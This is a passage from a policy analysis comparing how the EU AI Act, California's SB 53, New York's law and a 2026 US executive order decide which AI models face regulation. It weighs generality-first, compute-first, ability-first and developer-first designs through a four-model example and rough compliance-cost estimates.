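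The Commission's scientific panel could alert it to a mistake, and companies that build products on the model could lodge complaints. Both are more likely for a popular chatbot than for a protein model with few customers. The Commission can also request information and evaluate models itself, but the guidelines describe these as powers over providers of general-purpose models. A company that received a request about its protein model could reply that it doesn't provide a general-purpose model, and the Commission would then probably have to show that it does.

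### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52(2), the provider of a general-purpose model that exceeds the threshold can claim that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must do so in the notification itself. The provider must also report the training compute there to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it estimated the figure.

A provider that argues its model falls short of the most advanced ones has to supply the evidence, which can be benchmark results or, if training hasn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data and training techniques. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on an inefficient training run has a better chance than one that used 2 × 10^26. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission shows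 the provider a draft of the decision and lets it respond.

Several rules discourage weak claims:

- The provider has to meet all the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers the argument.
- Safeguards are not a valid ground. A provider can't escape the classification by showing that its chatbot refuses to discuss weapons.
- A provider whose argument succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the information behind the decision was substantially incomplete or misleading.
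- The Commission can still designate the model later, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

A cautious weather company could notify the Commission anyway and argue that its model only forecasts the weather. However, the notification procedure is for deciding whether a general-purpose model is among the most advanced, not whether a model is general-purpose in the first place. Notifying might therefore look like an admission that the model is general-purpose, and the Commission could expect the company to meet the duties in the meantime. The company would probably do better to contact the AI Office informally, which the guidelines encourage providers to do during training.

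### California and New York

SB 53 has no comparable procedure. Its duties fall only on frontier developers, and a company whose only big model is narrow isn't one. Unlike in the EU, a developer can't rebut the compute threshold.

A court would have to settle any dispute over a model's generality. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and would normally have to prove that the model met all three conditions for a foundation model, including those with undefined terms such as "broad". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General update key definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

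At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $111 million, and the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 1% of that. A company could commit several violations, and a lawsuit would also hurt its reputation, but the EU's fines give it much more reason to check its classification carefully.

New York's amended law uses the same definitions. Few disputed models will appear in its registration portal, because a company that considers its model narrow has no reason to register. The state might instead hear of such a model from an employee, a customer or a newspaper.

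### A test of cyber ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on a test for one dangerous ability. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, or secret tests, of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
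2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

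Developers take part voluntarily, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. But the order, unlike SB 53, gives a company someone to ask about its model's status.

The order mentions neither training compute nor generality. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that covered frontier models are best described as highly capable general-purpose models. This may be true of the models officials have reviewed so far, but section 3(a) refers only to "AI models" with advanced cyber capabilities. Under this wording, the NSA's director could designate a model that can only break into computers, but not a protein model that can't hack, however dangerous it is.

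Nobody outside the process can check how the government interprets these words. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished the framework on schedule, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. More than ten companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August. Gao Ya (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the business outlet Yicai, wrote that the threshold was secret and that officials would share the details only with the companies at the meeting. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

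Gao also reported, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that advisers told the companies the government would not, for now, test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If the report is right, a hacking model whose developer planned to publish its parameters would escape review, even though criminals could then copy it and remove any safeguards.

There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but she objects that smaller companies and researchers have no way to learn what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The largest companies have an advantage here. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that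 open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Semafor pointed out in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that a company without a briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that officials publish the level of compute or capability that triggers a review of an AI model, but keep the tests secret. American export controls have long worked this way. The government published the length of encryption key that brought a product under the rules and kept its assessment methods classified. With a published threshold, the developer of a narrow hacking model would know when to expect a review.

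The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, officials write the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### The disputes of June 2026

The government has already stopped the release of models without applying any public test. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes this sequence and calls the decision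 "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress sees this as a response to what happened to Anthropic, and says the framework is voluntary in name only. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria, according to Gao.

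These disputes were about whether the models were dangerous, since nobody doubted that they were general. If officials don't publish a threshold, a company can't show that its model is below it, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI were held to the same standard. Any direct test of danger could have this problem.

### Four models under each design

A legislature could decide which models to cover in at least four ways:

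- Generality first: only a general model can be covered, and the law then checks its training compute. California and New York do this, as does the EU for systemic risk.
- Compute first: every developer above a threshold must notify the government, and can then claim an exemption by showing that its model is narrow. No law discussed here does exactly this. Executive Order 14110's interim rule came close, on the more natural reading, but had no exemption.
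- Ability first: the law covers any model that can do something dangerous, as Executive Order 14409 does for hacking.
- Developer first: the law covers companies above a certain size, whatever models they build.

Suppose four developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The first model forecasts the weather. The second designs proteins and could help a skilled team make a toxin. The third is an agent that is good at breaking into computers but can do nothing else. The fourth is a general assistant that can also break into computers. The table shows what happens to each model under these designs, with two versions of the compute-first and ability-first rules.

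| Design | Weather model | Protein model | Cyber-only agent | General assistant | Who must report | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality first, as in California | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Developer of the assistant | The state, if it disputes a claim that a model is narrow |
| Compute first, exempting narrow models | Exempt after notice | Probably exempt after notice | Exempt after notice | Covered | All four developers | The developer |
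| Compute first, exempting only narrow models that are also shown to be safe | Exempt after notice | Covered | Covered | Covered | All four developers | The developer |
| Ability first, as in Executive Order 14409 | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Nobody: participation is voluntary | The government, through its tests |
| Ability first, mandatory and including biology | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Every developer that has to submit a model for testing | The government, through its tests |
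| Developer first, with a $500 million revenue line | Covered if its developer is large | Covered if its developer is large | Covered if its developer is large | Covered if its developer is large | Large developers | Nobody has to prove what a model can do |

The generality-first rule and the simpler compute-first rule cover the same model, but under the compute-first rule the government receives notices about the other three. An official who read that a company had trained an agent solely to break into computers could ask who had access to it, or tell legislators that the law had a gap.

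Who loses when the evidence is unclear also depends on the order. The order hardly matters for the weather model, whose developer can point to the training data and the output to show that it is narrow. The protein model is a closer case, since it may do five things that a biologist would call separate tasks. If neither side can show whether those tasks make it general, California loses its lawsuit under a generality-first rule, while the developer doesn't get its exemption under a compute-first rule.

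It would be odd to use the extra information to exempt every narrow model, because the cyber-only agent would then be exempt as soon as its developer proved that it could only hack. The stricter version avoids this by also requiring evidence of safety. But proving that a protein model is safe is much harder than proving that it is narrow, so a legislature would have to specify which tests were enough. Otherwise, the exemption might cover only models as obviously harmless as the weather model.

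An ability-first rule comes closest to what legislators care about, but it has two practical problems. The government can test an ability only once a model has it, usually late in training or afterwards. Someone also has to choose which models to test. Executive Order 14409 relies on companies to volunteer, so a company worried about the result could decline. De Mooy's public figure would help with this, and if the figure were an amount of compute, the rule would in effect start with compute and then test for danger.

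The government also needs an agency that can run the tests and act on the results. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer and found that none outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public evaluation bodies they found had the power to act on their results. A country that copied the American order without creating such powers might learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to do anything about it.

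### Rules for companies instead of models

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold matters only after a model has passed the generality test, so a company with $50 billion in revenue and a very large cyber-only agent has no duties under the law if it has no frontier model. A developer-first rule would start with revenue and cover all the company's models, or at least all its large ones.

There is a reasonable case for a test based on a company's revenue. Accountants already calculate revenue, so the test avoids arguments over the meaning of "broad" or "competently". A company could not avoid the law by describing a model as narrow, and would not have to classify each new version of a model. Many precautions also apply to the whole company, such as protecting its computers from thieves, limiting which staff can use a model and deciding who can stop a training run. A company that neglects these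 is a risk whether its models are general or narrow.

The nearest existing example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes commitments by each company to check its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, in training and in use, and to employ an internal team and an external auditor. The description has no generality test, so the commitments would presumably cover a signatory's cyber-only agent. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce these dates.

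The main weakness of a revenue threshold is that it can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Investors could pay for the cyber-only agent's $111 million of compute before the company had sold anything. A spending threshold would work better here, and the $100 million one in the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered this start-up. But a spending threshold can still miss a company that cheaply fine-tunes somebody else's model. It also covers a wealthy weather company, whose auditors would then have to look for biological threats in a forecasting model.

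### Paperwork and silence

Either design can impose duties on a harmless model or leave a dangerous one unreported. Legislators are more likely to hear about the first mistake, because companies will complain about unnecessary duties but have no reason to complain about a notice they never had to send. A generality-first law can therefore seem accurate until a narrow model causes an incident.

The cost of unnecessary duties depends heavily on what the law requires. Suppose 30 models exceed 10^26 operations, five of them are narrow, and a short notice costs a developer $50,000 in staff and legal time. Notices for the narrow models would cost $250,000. Assuming a catastrophic incident under California's definition costs $1 billion, the notices would be worth their cost if they reduced the chance of such an incident by at least 1 in 4,000. If the law instead required a full safety framework,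 testing and audits at $5 million per model, compliance for the five would cost $25 million, and the chance would have to fall by at least 1 in 40.

These costs are invented, but the difference between them is probably realistic. That difference is a reason to ask the developers of all very large models for a short notice and keep the expensive duties for models that might do serious harm. A compute-first law with an exemption could work this way. The weather company would send its notice with a description of its data and have nothing more to do.

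The benefit is less certain than the cost. A notice can prevent harm only if an official understands it and has the power to respond. Collecting details of dangerous models in one place also creates a target for thieves. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk about the information the government gathers under Executive Order 14409. A notice that gave only the compute, the type of data and the purpose would reveal less, but it would also be easier to make misleading.

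The better order also depends on the compute threshold. At 10^26 operations, a compute-first law would currently affect only a handful of models of any kind, so a regulator could look at every one. At the Commission's 10^23 FLOP, it would affect hundreds, including many small language models, transcription tools and image editors, and the regulator would have to read all their claims for exemption. Starting with generality makes more sense at that level, since most of the narrow models are harmless and reviewing each would take time away from the few that aren't.
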